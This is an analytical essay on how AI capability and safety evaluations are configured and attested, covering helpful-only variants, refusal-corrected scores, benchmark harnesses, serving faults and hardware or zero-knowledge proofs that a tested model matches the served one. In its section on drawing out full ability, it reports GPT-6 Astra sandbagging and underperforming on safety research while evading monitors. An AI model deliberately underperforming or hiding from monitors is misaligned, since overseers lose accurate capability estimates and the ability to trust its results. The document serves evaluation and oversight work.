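The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) describes a test of whether GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit a route into a simulated company network by themselves. The institute built the network, called Zero Energy, without a deliberate way in and had its security design reviewed. Both Astra models succeeded.

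The AI Security Institute states in the abstract that it tested the models "with cyber safeguards disabled", so the results do not show how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public deployment. This statement prevents the most likely misreading, that anyone with a ChatGPT account could now break into such a network.

The phrase "cyber safeguards disabled" could still describe two of the three states. If the institute switched off only the classifiers, the models broke in despite their trained refusals, which would suggest those refusals offer little protection against this kind of attack. If it used helpful-only variants, the result measures only the models' ability to break in.

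In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that all evaluations use the final snapshot with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. This default is good practice because it tells readers that safeguards were on for any unlabelled result, though the word "safeguards" doesn't make clear whether the classifiers were also running. In the later card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic is clearer about the agent tests, which it ran without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

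The two cards describe helpful-only models differently. Anthropic says the helpful-only version of Opus 5 "does not include any safeguards", while the variant of Opus 5.5 it tested on covert influence campaigns had "reduced safety training". That variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. "Reduced safety training" may only be looser wording. But a model with some safety training left might still refuse a few steps or make a weak attempt, and its score would then understate what it can do.

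Anthropic ran the biology tests on several snapshots of Opus 5 and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's ceiling. This is a cautious estimate, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five equally able snapshots each had a standard error of three percentage points, the highest score would average about 3.5 points above the true value.

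Nobody can tell from the published score which snapshot produced it. Opus 5's 0.59 on the Virology Capabilities Test and its scores on other biology tests may come from different snapshots, so together they may not describe any single model. An attestation that used these scores would have to list every snapshot or give a separate weight hash for each score, because one hash could not cover them all.

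### From a helpful-only score to the released model

Suppose the evaluator of Model X used a helpful-only variant. The hospital group will never use that variant, but the low score may still tell it something about the released model. The argument goes like this:

1. The helpful-only variant scored below the danger threshold.
2. The score captures nearly everything the variant can do on the test.
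3. The variant and the released model come from the same checkpoint, and later training has not made the released model more capable.
4. Removing the refusals did not make the variant less capable.
5. So the released model is also below the threshold, even if all its safeguards fail.

The earlier argument for reusing o1's results allowed for ability gained in later training. This one must also allow for e, the ability that the test failed to draw out, and r, the ability lost when the developer removed the refusals. Let S be the variant's score, d the ability that the released model gained afterwards, and T the threshold. The conclusion holds if S + e + r + d < T. If S is far below T, the conclusion can hold despite fairly large errors, but a score just below T establishes very little.

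#### Whether the score is low

On many biology tests, models now score too high for developers to argue that they lack dangerous capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% in virology is almost three times the expert baseline. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 as notable on its two long virology tasks, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. When a model is above the threshold, its developer has to argue that the safeguards work, and a helpful-only test can't show that.

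The argument still holds in other areas. Anthropic found that even without its safeguards, Opus 5 was far from able to conduct an influence operation unaided. The fully trained model refused the same tasks, so testing only that model would not have shown whether it could do them.

#### Whether the test draws out the variant's full ability

A model whose refusals have been removed can still sandbag, or deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform strategically without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that the model also quietly underperformed on AI safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. If a helpful-only variant kept such a tendency, its low score would look the same as one caused by a lack of ability.

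Anthropic's check for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 is useful here because the sample included a helpful-only snapshot. As quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the grading model checked for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. But checking transcripts would work less well on a model that can underperform without leaving signs of it. Mowshowitz also worries about sandbagging in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results. Some of those scores fell slightly, but the worry comes more from a general concern than from the scores.

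Honest effort may not be enough either. Anthropic says that getting as much scientific help as possible out of a model is "challenging and error-prone" even for expert researchers. Evaluators should therefore assume that e is above zero, and it may be large for long tasks.

#### Whether the variant comes from the released model's checkpoint

A helpful-only variant made from a checkpoint a month older than the released model has the same weakness as any other early checkpoint. Evaluators normally rely on the developer to tell them which checkpoint the variant came from, as SecureBio and METR did when they tested versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals. OpenAI has since updated that model, and whether the results from those versions still apply depends on how much ability the update added.

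A helpful-only variant with the right ancestor can still lack some of the released model's training. If the developer makes the variant by training the finished model to stop refusing, it has had all the training that made the released model useful. If the developer instead branches off earlier and leaves out the safety examples, the variant may miss later improvements. An attestation with only the label "helpful-only" doesn't distinguish the two methods.

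#### Whether removing refusals reduces ability

Further training can damage skills it was not meant to affect, so a helpful-only variant could be less capable than the released model. The available evidence suggests the effect on knowledge is small. If the railfree variant is one of the four that scored 59% to 62% on the virology test, removing its refusals changed its score by about three points at most.

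LatchBio, a biology software company, found something similar when refusals increased. The latest version of xAI's Grok 4.6 was much better than earlier versions at distinguishing disguised dangerous tasks from routine research, and it still scored near the top on LatchBio's tests of general biology. But LatchBio compared product versions, and xAI may have changed several things between them. A controlled experiment would copy one checkpoint, change only the copy's refusals, and run every test on both the original and the copy.

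Such an experiment is hardest on the tasks that matter most, because the copy with refusals won't attempt them. On the DNA-screening benchmark, the safeguarded GPT-5.6 Sol refused outright while the railfree variant set a new record, so their capabilities couldn't be compared. The first GPT-6.2 Astra variant offers an unusual opportunity because it had supposedly normal training and refused only 2.1% of requests. Comparing its score with the railfree variant's 69.8% would measure r fairly directly, although the harmless substitutions would complicate the result.

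Anthropic takes the highest score across snapshots, which also suggests some doubt about this step. If the helpful-only version always scored highest, the company would not need to run the others to find the maximum.

### Whether refusal-corrected scores can replace a helpful-only test

When a developer doesn't provide a helpful-only variant, an evaluator can test a model that refuses some questions and leave those questions out of the score. If the model refuses R of N questions and gets C right, its raw score is C/N and its refusal-corrected score is C/(N − R). SecureBio's virology scores for GPT-6.2 Astra are refusal-corrected. SecureBio notes that they measure performance on the questions the model answered, not the help users would get with production safeguards.

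Correcting for refusals and partial answers can change a conclusion. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33% on OpenAI's 60-question biology test when these counted as wrong and 90.00% when they counted as right. Those figures imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 wrong answers. Leaving out the 16 gives 38/44, or about 86%, which moves the score from well below OpenAI's 80% threshold of concern to above it.

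The correction assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. Without this assumption, the model's real score could be anywhere from C/N, if it would have got every refused question wrong, to (C + R)/N, if it would have got them all right. The width of that range is R/N, the refusal rate. The uncertainty is negligible at a refusal rate of 2.1% and about 27 points for OpenAI's test. At a refusal rate of 100%, the correction divides zero by zero and gives no score, as would happen with the updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra on the DNA-screening benchmark.

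Models also don't refuse at random. On a protein-design benchmark, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results of any model on every task it attempted, but that it refused the highest-level planning steps. A score corrected for refusals would measure only its skill at the remaining steps, not at planning, where a novice may most need help.

Partial refusals cause a different error. If a model gives a vague answer or swaps one input for another without saying so, the grader may count the answer as a mistake instead of a refusal. The corrected score is then too low, and an evaluator who treats it as an upper bound will be too reassured.

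A corrected score is a reasonable substitute for a helpful-only model's score on a knowledge test with few refusals, but a poor one on dangerous agent tasks, where evaluators most need a helpful-only model. Any attestation that gives a corrected score should also give the refusal rate, so that readers can work out the range of possible scores from the two.

### Why a helpful-only test can't measure the safeguards

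An evaluator can infer the released model's abilities from a helpful-only variant's score because the two models have the same knowledge. The score can't be used to judge the released model's safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, because the variant doesn't have them.

SecureBio reported that the railfree GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8% on the DNA-screening benchmark and the railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%. With classifiers off and trained refusals in place, GPT-6 Astra refused every request and the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused almost none. Someone who had only the railfree scores would have thought the newer model was slightly safer.

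A high helpful-only score isn't evidence of weak safeguards, either. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy shows what an attacker could gain by getting past the protections, not how likely the attacker is to get past them. An insurer would need to know both, and only tests with safeguards on can measure that likelihood.

Testing each layer separately isn't enough for that. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the production safeguards, it warned that the results measured "only one layer" of its protection. Suppose 10% of attacks get past the trained refusals and 10% get past the classifiers. If the two layers fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both, but the figure could be as high as 10% if the same disguises work against both. The evaluator has to attack the whole production system to measure the actual rate.

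LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself, while the other models it tested relied overwhelmingly on separate moderation. Switching off the classifiers would therefore change Grok 4.6's refusal rate very little but could change the others' a lot.

Results for the production system also go out of date sooner. A helpful-only result can remain informative for as long as the weights stay the same, but an operator can change a classifier at any time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports results from repeatedly testing models on 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless or nearly so. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts rose from 46% to 74%. At first the model itself produced the refusals, but later almost all of them were blocks by a classifier, which suggests that Google had added or tightened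 a filter. Grok 4.7's rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month, again because of changes in blocking outside the model.

The hospital group would probably have noticed a change in Claude Opus 5.5. The model answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline biology prompts on October 29, 2026 and 56.7% a week later, when it still refused about 99% of the dangerous ones. SecureBio attributes the difference to system-level safeguards, so a helpful-only test would presumably have given the same result on both dates.

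## Scaffolds, tools and inference settings

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100% and 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to learn unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. Faisal (2026) reports both scores in *ARC Prize 2026* and attributes the gap to the harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. The higher score came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, and the lower one from the standard harness that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, uses to compare companies. A reader who knew only the hash of the weights and the exact state of the safeguards wouldn't know which score to expect.

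The choice of harness also affects which model scores highest. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapted harness and 49.8% without one, an even larger gap than GPT-6.2 Astra's.

Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores may come from a slightly different version than the one released. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports an OpenAI employee as saying that some people had early access before the company made changes in the last days before launch, and that there were no new tests in between. If ARC Prize tested the model during the early-access period, its results predate the changes.

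### What differs between the two harnesses

ARC Prize's September report on the previous model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes both harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward as it plays. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. It also uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

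OpenAI had measured the effect of these two features in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. With both features on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

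ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, on games it doesn't publish. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
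| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points on the standard harness and about 3 on the adapter, so any claim about how much it matters for this model has to name the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

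OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra featured the 99.9% score. Many people, including TNW in its early coverage, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the jump from 7.8% to 99.9% came from the software.

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which setup gives the better measurement. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended the standard setup because leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize now publishes both results with separate labels, which seems right, since the standard result helps people compare models and the OpenAI-recommended one is closer to what a ChatGPT or Codex user gets.

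### The settings that identify a test

*Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) reviews 22 model and system cards and finds that developers often report the same benchmark under different conditions. Each setting below can change a result while the weights stay the same.

#### Scaffold and version

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores of 13.3% and 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games compare with a third score of 95.35%, reported by Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use the program to plan its moves. The Strands Agents project, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. Outside teams can normally run only the public games,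 so the two Claude scores may come from different games as well as different software.

Scaffolds change too, so an attestation needs the scaffold's version as well as its name. ARC Prize's harness is open source, so an evaluator who used it could give the Git commit hash. For a private scaffold, the evaluator could hash the code and keep a copy.

#### System prompt

ARC Prize has revised the standard harness's default system prompt. Its posts on testing Claude Opus 4.8, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, link to a change that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward and clarifies that the harness will execute the last action it mentions. A model that missed the first point would lose its plans, and one that missed the second might trigger moves it had mentioned only as options. The name "the standard harness" covers results from both before and after the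 change.

#### Tools and network access

*The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) compares several models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% without tools, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro at 42.7%. With tools, GPT-5.4 Pro led with 58.7% to Gemini's 51.4%, although the companies didn't provide identical tools.

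Under ARC Prize's testing policy, tools are off unless the published configuration file lists them. Web search is off for the additional reason that it could leak the unpublished games. If Model X could search the web during its undisclosed test, it might have looked up answers, and its search terms might likewise have revealed some of the questions.

A code interpreter can make an even bigger difference on some tasks. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox for running code, the model built maze solvers and planners, and in longer runs it also built small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize regards those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

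#### Reasoning effort

A label such as "high" can identify the reasoning effort only if the developer keeps its meaning fixed. OpenAI's draft announcement for GPT-6 Astra, sent to journalists in advance, gave an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%. That matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the 99.9% that spread after the launch matches its result at high effort. OpenAI probably just chose the better run.

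The reasoning level tested also has to be one that customers can use. TNW reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication, and that the higher figure comes from a reasoning level the company doesn't sell. OpenAI said it was considering whether to change the figure back.

#### Token, money and time budgets

A model that runs out of budget may fail a task it would have finished with more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks as incorrect if the model did not complete them. ARC Prize's policy caps each run at $10,000, though every GPT-6 Astra run in the table cost more.

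Dollar limits can have odd effects. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six, so a $30,000 cap would have let it finish and stopped the other five. Prices also change. According to TecStudio, GPT-6.2 Astra costs about 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, so the same budget buys about 25% more tokens. A token limit avoids this problem. How much a model can do within a time limit depends on how quickly the servers respond, which may vary with demand.

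#### Number of attempts and how to choose among them

The programmer Simon Willison quotes a GPT-6 Astra score of 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code). If attempts at the same task are independent, the average success rate on one attempt could be from about 70% to 99.2%. The low end applies if all the tasks are equally hard for the model, and the high end if it always solves some and never solves the rest.

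Evaluators can also combine several attempts in different ways. Suppose Model X answers yes-or-no questions three times each, and every attempt has an independent 60% chance of being right:

| Rule for scoring a question | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average the three attempts | 60% |
| Take the majority answer | 65% |
| Count it as correct if any attempt is right | 94% |
| Count it as correct only if all three are right | 22% |

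The 95.35% from Zeng and colleagues also depends on a rule of this kind. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol at one reasoning level, used a higher level to repeat every game that scored below 80, and kept the better score for each game. They disclose the rule, so readers can allow for it.

#### Temperature

At temperature T, the software in effect raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose one word decides whether Model X refuses a dangerous request, and at T = 1 it refuses 90% of the time. At T = 0.5 it refuses 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 99% of the time. At T = 2 it refuses only 75% of the time. At T = 0 the software always picks the more likely word, so an evaluator would record a 100% refusal rate even though the model complies 10% of the time at T = 1.

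#### Context limit

The evaluator should state the context limit, which is how much text the model can work with at once, and what happens when a task exceeds it. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness dropped the oldest messages after 175,000 characters. OpenAI set its own version to 175,000 tokens, the pieces a tokenizer cuts text into. The change made little difference because the games consist mostly of grids in which each character is one token. English averages roughly four characters per token, so in a test based on scientific papers, OpenAI's limit would allow about four times as much text as the standard one. An attestation that gave the limit as "175,000" without a unit would be ambiguous.

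### Parallel-compute modes

Some services offer a more expensive mode in which the model works on the same question several times in parallel. Software then picks one of the answers, or perhaps combines them. OpenAI sells such modes under the name "pro".

OpenAI said in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that gpt-5-thinking-pro was gpt-5-thinking with parallel computation switched on. It called the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the pro mode and did not repeat most of the tests. It made an exception for biology, because gpt-5-thinking was close to the High threshold there and parallel computation could raise some scores.

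The argument has the same form as the one for reusing o1's earlier results, and it holds if the parallel mode's gain is smaller than the distance to the threshold.

The gain can be large in principle. If the ordinary mode has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, and the pro mode selects one of eight independent answers, the pro mode could score up to 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Reaching that score would require it to select a correct answer whenever the eight include one, so the real gain should be smaller. A mode that combines parts of several answers, rather than only choosing among them, could exceed this limit.

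#### Releases without their own tests

Mahajan and a co-author accidentally ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which cost them $6,000, and found that Pro did considerably better. They could not find any published safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro to compare with theirs. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, the system card again covered only the Thinking version.

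They first described this as releasing the world's best model without safety tests. After readers responded, they added that the pro versions were probably software on top of the Thinking models, and that others had complained about the same practice since o3-pro in 2025. Miles Brundage argued then that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He thought OpenAI should have said so if it had decided a full assessment wasn't worthwhile.

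One commenter defended OpenAI by arguing that if the pro mode uses the same weights, tests of the underlying model should already have established that it is safe with any scaffold, including one that an attacker builds. The commenter added that withholding the pro mode would not prevent much, because anyone can approximate it by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer.

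The defence works only if the original tests allowed for scaffolds at least as strong as the pro mode. Readers can check this only if the developer states the number of attempts and how it chose among them. Mahajan and the co-author also note that OpenAI charges much more for GPT-5.4 Pro and lists it separately for developers, which suggests that the company considers it meaningfully more capable. They don't think GPT-5.4 Pro is likely to pose a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's classifiers still protect it.

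#### Whether the mode is a new system

A pro mode that runs eight attempts instead of one has the same weight hash as the ordinary mode if it uses the same weights. But the extra attempts can materially change what users can accomplish, so the pro mode is a different system for claims about that, even if engineers think of it as a setting. The difference may not matter for claims about which facts the weights contain.

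A dangerously high score in ordinary mode is good evidence that the pro mode is dangerous too, because more attempts rarely make a model less capable, but a low score in ordinary mode is weaker evidence that the pro mode is safe.

A refusal rate measured on single attempts may be too high or too low for the pro mode. If each of eight attempts independently has a 90% chance of ending in a refusal, there is a 57% chance that at least one doesn't. Software that ranks complete answers higher might then choose the harmful one, while software that ranks cautious answers higher would make the mode safer. Evaluators therefore have to test refusals in the pro mode itself.

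### Faults in the serving software

The evaluator can specify all these settings correctly and still get results from a system that isn't working properly. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults, none involving new weights, that had intermittently made Claude's answers worse during August and early September.

The first began on August 5, when some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for a much longer context limit. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than others.

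On August 25 Anthropic introduced the other two problems. A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. A separate change to the code that picks the next word exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. It was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on apparently unrelated details, such as whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

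An evaluator who tested Claude Sonnet 4 in the last week of August could have used the right name, prompt and temperature and still got a score that depended partly on which servers handled the requests. A hash of the model's weights would have matched throughout. The faults also affected Anthropic's own service more than the versions that Amazon and Google host, so scores could have differed depending on which company hosted the model.

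The serving software, the type of chip and the numerical precision are therefore part of the configuration. Outside evaluators usually can't see them, and Anthropic's own tests didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. But an evaluator can record the time of each request, the hosting company and any request identifier. If the developer later announces a fault, it can use these records to check which answers came from the affected servers, and the evaluator can repeat those questions.

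### Why the same setup gives different results

Repeating a test under identical settings rarely produces identical answers. OpenAI's demonstration with the fingerprint showed that answers can differ even at zero temperature, and rounding explains how. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally likely, the resulting difference can change which one the model writes.

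A configuration determines how likely each possible output is, so a test score is one draw from a range of possible scores. Binding an attestation to a configuration fixes those probabilities, but someone who repeats the test may still get a different score.

Scores on a short test can vary widely between runs. If Model X has a 70% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60), or about 6 percentage points. Two runs of the unchanged system would differ by more than 8 points about a third of the time. To detect a real change of 5 points with reasonable confidence, an evaluator would need about a dozen runs before the change and a dozen after. Scores vary less if the model consistently gets some questions right and others wrong.

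ARC Prize bases each result on a single run. In the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum effort, a difference that may well be due to chance. The 36-point gap between the harnesses at maximum effort is far too large to be due to chance.

When journalists asked about its revised scores, OpenAI said that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold and the run. Of these, only variation between runs is noise in the sense used here. A different checkpoint or scaffold makes a different system configuration, so a developer that counts these differences as noise could treat one system's result as another's.

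## Proving which model ran without revealing it

An evaluator can list the weight hash, safeguards, scaffold and settings of Model X, but if the test ran on the developer's servers, readers must trust the developer's claim that this configuration produced the score. The developer could settle the matter by handing over the weights, but few developers of closed models will do that. Researchers have worked out two ways to check this claim while keeping the weights secret. A processor can sign a statement of what it is running, or the developer can supply a mathematical proof that weights with a given hash produced the result.

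### Running the test in a protected area

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory so that the operating system and other software on the machine can't read or alter it. The steps below combine two designs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes safety tests run inside such an environment, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to scoring grant applications.

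1. The processor loads a program into the protected area and hashes it. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The program generates its own keys for encryption and signing. The private halves never leave the protected area.
3. The evaluator sends a fresh random value, called a nonce. The processor signs the measurement, the program's public keys and the nonce with a private key built into the chip. The signed message is the hardware attestation report.
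4. The evaluator and the developer both check the report. The developer then encrypts the weights so that only the program can read them, and the evaluator does the same with the questions and the scoring code.
5. The program decrypts and hashes everything it received, runs the test, and releases a single overall result.
6. The program signs the result together with the hashes, and the signed record goes into a public log.

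The developer never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights, which suits a secret test like the one for Model X.

The nonce is there to stop the developer from reusing an old report. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the core of a report as

σ = Sign(k; H(code), n)

where k is the chip's private key, H(code) is the measurement and n is the nonce. Without n, a developer could save a report from a day when the right program was running and send it again after changing the program. With n, the saved report contains last week's random value and the evaluator rejects it.

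According to Bicakci, a verifier checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker's certificate, that the nonce is the one the verifier sent, and that the measurement matches a reference manifest of approved hashes. In Bicakci's design, the manifest has entries for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. When the agency adopts the policy, it signs the manifest and puts it in a public log, so the agency can't later redefine what it approved.

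In several designs, the processor hashes only the program, and the program hashes the weights when they arrive. A reader then has to trust that the program does this correctly. Schnabl and colleagues would publish the program and its build instructions, so that anyone could rebuild it and check whether its hash matches the measurement.

Sokolov (2026) tried these checks on a software emulation of a security chip in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. A fresh report on the right configuration passed. When Sokolov changed the value that stood in for a real model, the signature was still valid but the measurement no longer matched the reference. An old report failed the nonce check, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine report failed too. The experiment shows that the checks catch the cheating they are meant to catch, but it doesn't show that any real chip is secure.

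### Proving the result mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. Suppose a model had only two weights, a and b, and answered the input (2, 3) by computing 2a + 3b. A developer that reported the answer 31 could prove that it knows values of a and b that match the published hash and satisfy 2a + 3b = 31. A checker would learn that the developer has such weights, but not what they are.

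South and colleagues extend this to whole neural networks. Their software converts a model into a list of equations, one or more for each step of its computation. A one-off setup produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. The developer runs the model on each test question as usual, then uses the proving key to generate a proof with the weights as a secret input. Anyone with the verification key can confirm that weights with hash H(W) produced that answer to that question.

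The developer can publish all these proofs together and let readers work out the score, but competitors could then train a copycat model on the published answers. A further proof can combine the others and reveal only the score, though readers still learn the model's general architecture.

This method doesn't depend on any chip maker, but its setup uses random numbers that must be destroyed, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. South and colleagues rely on a public ceremony in which many people contribute randomness, and the setup is safe if at least one of them deletes their share.

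The developer generates the proofs, so it has to see the test questions. This is acceptable for a public benchmark, but an evaluator who wanted to hide a biology test from the developer would need trusted hardware.

### Joining the test result to the service

A signed score shows what the tested weights did, and customers may still reach different ones. South and colleagues describe a "Volkswagen scenario", in which a vendor trains a model to be safer at some cost to performance, reports its safety results, and then serves the version without that training. The hospital group therefore needs evidence for two claims about Model X:

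- Weights with hash h produced the low score.
- Weights with hash h produced the answer the group has just received.

Either can be true without the other. The hash joins them, provided that somebody checks it again whenever the model is in use.

In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the service also runs in a protected area. Its program fetches the signed test record from the public log. When the developer loads the weights, the program hashes them and stops if the hash differs from the one in the record. Each answer comes back with a signature that covers the model's hash, the question, the answer and the test result. If the hospital group's software rejects any answer without a valid signature for h, the developer can't quietly move the group to another model.

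Other prototypes also cover both links. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses separate programs to sign test results and individual answers, and *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam and colleagues) does the same for language models.

| Design | What it ties to the test result | What it ties to an answer in service |
|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Hashes of the model and test set | Hashes of the model and question |
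| South and colleagues | Hash of the weights, and the test questions | Hash of the weights, and the question |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Hashes of the model, test code and test set | Hash of the model, the question and the test result |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Hashes of the model, tokenizer and test set, and the graphics card's own report | Hashes of the model, tokenizer, question and any earlier conversation, and the graphics card's own report |

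A system like this would have exposed the o1 mismatch on launch day. The hacking scores would have come with the near-final checkpoint's hash, which would not have matched the release version's hash on customers' answers.

The link is weaker if the developer tests a compressed model and serves the original. Schnabl and colleagues allow this, and have the protected area sign a record that the compressed model was made from the original. In their experiments, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the original 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in other settings. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a similar gap would make the served model look safer than it is, even with every signature valid.

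South and colleagues built a system in which zero-knowledge proofs are too slow to accompany every answer, so they propose answering first and proving later. A customer can challenge any past answer, and the provider must then prove that the tested weights can produce it. Suppose the developer of Model X secretly answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model, the hospital group challenges 1% of answers at random, and a substituted answer always fails the challenge. Each answer then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the developer. Over 5,000 answers, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

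As South and colleagues acknowledge, a proof made later shows only that the provider has weights that could have given the answer, not that it used them at the time. This matters a lot for a yes-or-no answer, which the cheaper model would often have given too, but hardly at all for a page of text, which another model would almost never reproduce.

### Costs, from 2024 to 2026

In their 2024 work, Duddu and colleagues ran Laminator in the protected area of an Intel processor. The models were tiny, with between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights, and classified census records, faces and film reviews. Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test. For a film-review model with about two million weights, hashing and signing took 0.14 seconds of a test that lasted almost 109 minutes.

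Signing individual answers added proportionally more time. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to produce an answer, and a hardware signature added almost 30 milliseconds. When the chip instead attested once to a key generated by the program, and the program signed each answer with that key, the added time fell to 0.88 milliseconds, which is a practical reason to give the program its own signing key.

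South and colleagues, also in 2024, needed about 46 minutes to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 weights. Each step produces one token, so a 60-question test with one-token answers would take about 46 hours unless several machines shared the work. The proving key took up 219 gigabytes. Checking a proof took less than three seconds, so the method appealed to people despite the time and storage needed to make one.

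By 2025, Schnabl and colleagues had tested the hardware approach on a language model in real use, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They used a version compressed to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit in the protected memory of an Amazon server. Amazon's protected areas had no graphics card, and the model generated only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary card.

| Where the model ran | Price per 100,000 tokens |
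|---|---|
| Protected area, no graphics card | $5.80 |
| Ordinary server, no graphics card | $2.61 |
| Ordinary server with a graphics card | $0.12 |

The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics card, but these prices imply about 48 times. The 21.7 figure is the ratio for the ordinary server. Protection only about doubled the price, and the rest of the increase came from running without a graphics card.

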